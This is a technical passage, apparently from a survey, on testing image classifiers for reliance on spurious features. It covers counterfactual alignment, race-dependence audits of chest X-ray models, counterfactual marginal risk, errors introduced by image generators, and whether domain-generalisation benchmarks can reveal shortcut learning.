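Cohen and colleagues proposed counterfactual alignment as an alternative to pair tests, which require someone to choose a factor to edit. Their method changes the image in whatever way lowers the classifier's score, then measures what else has changed. It needs a set of other classifiers for comparison and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it.

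1. Encode the image, rebuild it, and record every classifier's output.
2. Calculate which change to the code would lower the output of the classifier under test, called the base classifier, most steeply.
3. Move the code in that direction until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again.
4. Rebuild the image from the new code and run every classifier on it.
5. For each comparison classifier, divide the change in its output by the change in the base classifier's output.

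The result is the *relative change*. A value near 1 means that the two outputs fell together, 0 means that the comparison classifier's output did not change, and −1 means that it rose as the other fell.

Cohen and colleagues applied this test to classifiers for 40 facial attributes, with 400 images per class. The labels for "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, and so were the classifiers' predictions, but the relative change between them was low. For "pointy nose" and "smiling", the correlation in the data was weak but the relative change was high. A correlation in the training labels is therefore a poor guide to what a classifier uses.

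To check the method, they added 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to a "smiling" classifier. On an example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This makes the planted bias easy to detect, but 0.97 does not measure its size, since eyebrows accounted for only 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall in the combined output.

They also tested three bird classifiers on Waterbirds, using a classifier for water backgrounds as the comparison. The relative change was 0.35 for the baseline, 0.25 for GroupDRO and 0.42 for Just Train Twice. On birds with mostly mismatched backgrounds, the areas under the ROC curve were 0.69, 0.92 and 0.65 respectively, so GroupDRO was both the least aligned with water and the best at classifying these birds.

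The test's main weakness is its comparison classifiers. If a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both respond to beaches, they appear aligned even though neither responds to the other's animal. The test can also miss reliance on the background, because a cow classifier that uses only the beach would show no alignment with a "beach" classifier that uses only the cow. The water classifier for the bird test was itself trained on Waterbirds images, so it may respond partly to the birds. The autoencoder also had difficulty changing details of birds, and the test cannot detect the use of a feature that the autoencoder cannot change.

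### Auditing X-ray models for dependence on race

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) turns the pair test into a statistical test of whether a diagnostic model's output depends on a patient's self-reported race. Comparing the rate of positive diagnoses between groups would not show this, because the disease may be more common in one group.

The audit program encodes each X-ray and shifts the code to remove information about race. A generative model then uses that code to produce versions of the image labelled Asian, Black and White. The program runs the diagnostic model on these versions and uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference within matched cases is larger than chance would explain. The diagnostic model fails the audit if the difference is significant at the 5% level. The published criterion compares one group's term with the sum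 over all groups, which even a perfectly invariant model would fail, so the sum is presumably meant to be an average. Because the test only compares averages, it can miss a dependence that raises the output for some patients and lowers it for others.

Ma and colleagues tested the audit on 1,000 classifiers for synthetic data, where the true counterfactuals are known, and on 100 classifiers for each of two chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They called a classifier biased if changing the attribute altered its expected prediction in more than 20% of cases.

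| Data | Biased classifiers that failed the audit | Least biased classifiers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

Some of the failures in the last column may be correct, because a classifier in that group can still change its prediction in up to a fifth of cases. Even so, a failed audit is a reason to investigate a model, not proof that it is biased. If 10 of 100 models were biased and the CheXpert rates applied, about 10 biased models would fail, along with about 14 of the other 90.

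The results on real X-rays are also weaker evidence than those on synthetic data. Nobody can observe the same patient with a different race, so Ma and colleagues calculated the true degree of bias from the codes of the same generative model that the audit used. An error in those codes could affect both the audit and the value they checked it against.

A race classifier assigned the intended label to 88.7% to 93.7% of the generated images. Other networks, trained to tell real images from generated ones, had an area under the ROC curve between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. But this test used only healthy patients, so it could not show whether signs of disease survive the edit. Ma and colleagues recommend that radiologists also inspect the images.

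### Averaging over age and sex

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, measure how well a classifier performs across many versions of each patient. The task is to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. For each X-ray, a generative model produces 16 versions, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. Two of their measures are easy to confuse:

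- the *counterfactual marginal risk*, which averages the 16 predictions and then computes the loss
- the *interventional expected risk*, which computes the loss on each version and then averages

Suppose a patient has the disease and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 on one version of the image and 0.3 on another. The average prediction is 0.6, which has a log loss of 0.51, while the average of the two losses is 0.65. Averaging the losses penalises instability that averaging the predictions partly hides.

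To test the measures, Ibrahim and colleagues took an ordinary classifier and made biased versions in three ways, each at three strengths. They raised the score for every female patient, removed training images to link sex with disease, or removed images to link age with disease. This gives nine steps at which the bias increases, and a good measure should rise at each one. These are the numbers of steps at which it did, averaged over three repetitions:

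| Training data → test data | Loss on real images | Counterfactual marginal risk | Interventional expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert → CheXpert | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR → MIMIC-CXR | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | 6.7 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

On CheXpert, the classifier with the strongest link between sex and disease had a loss of 0.443 on real images, compared with 0.444 for the ordinary classifier, so ordinary testing would have missed the bias. Its counterfactual marginal risk was 0.614, compared with 0.501 for the ordinary classifier. But this risk barely rose with the strength of the bias, and was already 0.610 for the classifier with the mildest bias.

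The ordinary classifier's rise from 0.444 to 0.501 is harder to interpret, because the classifier may depend somewhat on age or sex, or the generated images may have lost or distorted signs of disease. The measures are therefore better for comparing classifiers on the same generated images than for showing that a single classifier is free of bias.

Ibrahim and colleagues also count how often the diagnosis changes between the real image and its generated versions, which requires no disease labels. When they trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, the ordinary classifier's diagnosis changed in 14.3% of cases. With the strongest biases created by removing images, the figure was 15.8% for sex and 17.4% for age. A classifier that always gives the same diagnosis would score zero, so this count should be reported alongside accuracy.

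### When the image generator is wrong

Errors in the generator can bias these tests in either direction. If the edit is too weak, the classifier seems more robust than it is. In the mammogram pairs of Roschewitz and colleagues, a scanner classifier recognised the intended scanner in only 77% of edited images. If the edit had no effect in the remaining 23%, and a real change of scanner would alter the diagnosis in 10% of cases, the test would find changes in only 7.7%.

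If the edit also adds or removes signs of disease, a good classifier should change its answer, and the test wrongly counts that change as reliance on the nuisance feature. Generator artefacts that resemble disease can cause the same error. A simple control is to pass each image through the generator without changing the attribute. Any change in the classifier's answer then comes from the generator. Generating more images reduces sampling error but not this bias.

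The most misleading results arise when one generator makes both the training pairs and the test pairs. Suppose that in the three-variable model a generator is meant to raise only X₂ by 1, but always raises the cause, X₁, by 0.2 as well. Projection then gives the rule 0.83X₁ − 0.17X₂, as before. The next table shows how much each rule's prediction changes:

| Rule | New pairs from the same generator | X₂ alone rises by 1 |
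|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Projection: 0.83X₁ − 0.17X₂ | 0 | −0.17 |
| Causal rule: X₁ | 0.20 | 0 |

The projected rule passes the test perfectly although it still uses X₂, and the causal rule appears to fail. Holding out pairs does not prevent this, because the held-out pairs contain the same error. The test pairs should come from a different source, such as repeated photographs of one object or cut-and-paste composites. A second generator is a weaker safeguard if it was trained on the same data, since it may have learned the same false association.

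### Whether benchmarks can reveal the difference

Most papers compare methods on shared benchmarks, which may not distinguish reliance on causal features from reliance on spurious ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, across many models and datasets, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on new data. If nuisance features did much harm on those datasets, some models should have done better than others on the familiar data but worse on the new data.

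Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can stand in for a test of causal learning if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes weak enough in the test data. They also show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

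The three-variable model shows how weak "sufficiently weak" has to be. In training, X₂ equals Y plus noise, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) learns X₁/2 + X₂/2. At test time, X₂ equals cY plus the same noise, where c is a constant. The causal rule, which predicts X₁, has an error of 1 for any c.

| Link in the test data, c | Error of the ERM rule | Rule with the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.50 | ERM |
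| 0.5 | 0.88 | ERM |
| 0 | 1.50 | causal |
| −1 (reversed) | 3.50 | causal |

The causal rule does better than the rule that uses the nuisance feature only when c falls below about 0.38. The rule that uses the nuisance feature would therefore still score higher on a benchmark in which the link loses half its strength.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They concluded that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. This offers another reason why ERM is so hard to beat on DomainBed, but it does not show that invariant methods would win on better benchmarks.

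The relation between the two accuracies is an imperfect diagnostic because it also depends on label noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested networks on Coloured MNIST with a weaker link between colour and label than in training. The relation was positive when the training labels had little noise and negative when they had more.

An average over a whole test set can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and searched the test images for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy. They selected each subset with one group of models and evaluated it with another. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new images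 was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was 25% of the test images for Terra Incognita and 6% for PACS.

Such a subset is evidence of a shortcut but does not show what the shortcut is. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones, like the training data, showed bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame. Picking the images that models most often got wrong did not produce a negative correlation, so the subsets are not just collections of difficult pictures.

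A related dispute concerns tabular data, where researchers can choose the causal features by hand. In *Predictors from Causal Features Do Not Generalize Better to New Domains*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment. In every task, predictors using all the features did better than those restricted to causal ones.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that these data do not test the theory. They examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled causal changed a great deal between environments in how they related to the outcome, while many of the others hardly changed, so using all the features was bound to help. In their own simulation, the causal predictor did better than one using all the features only when the link between the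 other features and the outcome reversed. The reply is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little help to someone who has to choose features before seeing the new environment.

Benchmarks can rank methods differently even when they contain harmful correlations. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, report that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. They require a benchmark to make ERM fail on some groups, to show differences between methods, and to agree with benchmarks of similar difficulty. ImageNetBG, a benchmark of photographs with varied backgrounds, met none of these conditions. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups was 0.65 points on ImageNetBG, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

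To measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, Bell and colleagues train one network with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups. They then compute

K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted network) / P(worst group's labels | ERM network) ].

K is high if discouraging the shortcut makes the right answers in the worst group much more probable. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. A developer with group labels can calculate K for a new dataset and choose a method based on its results on the benchmark with the closest K.
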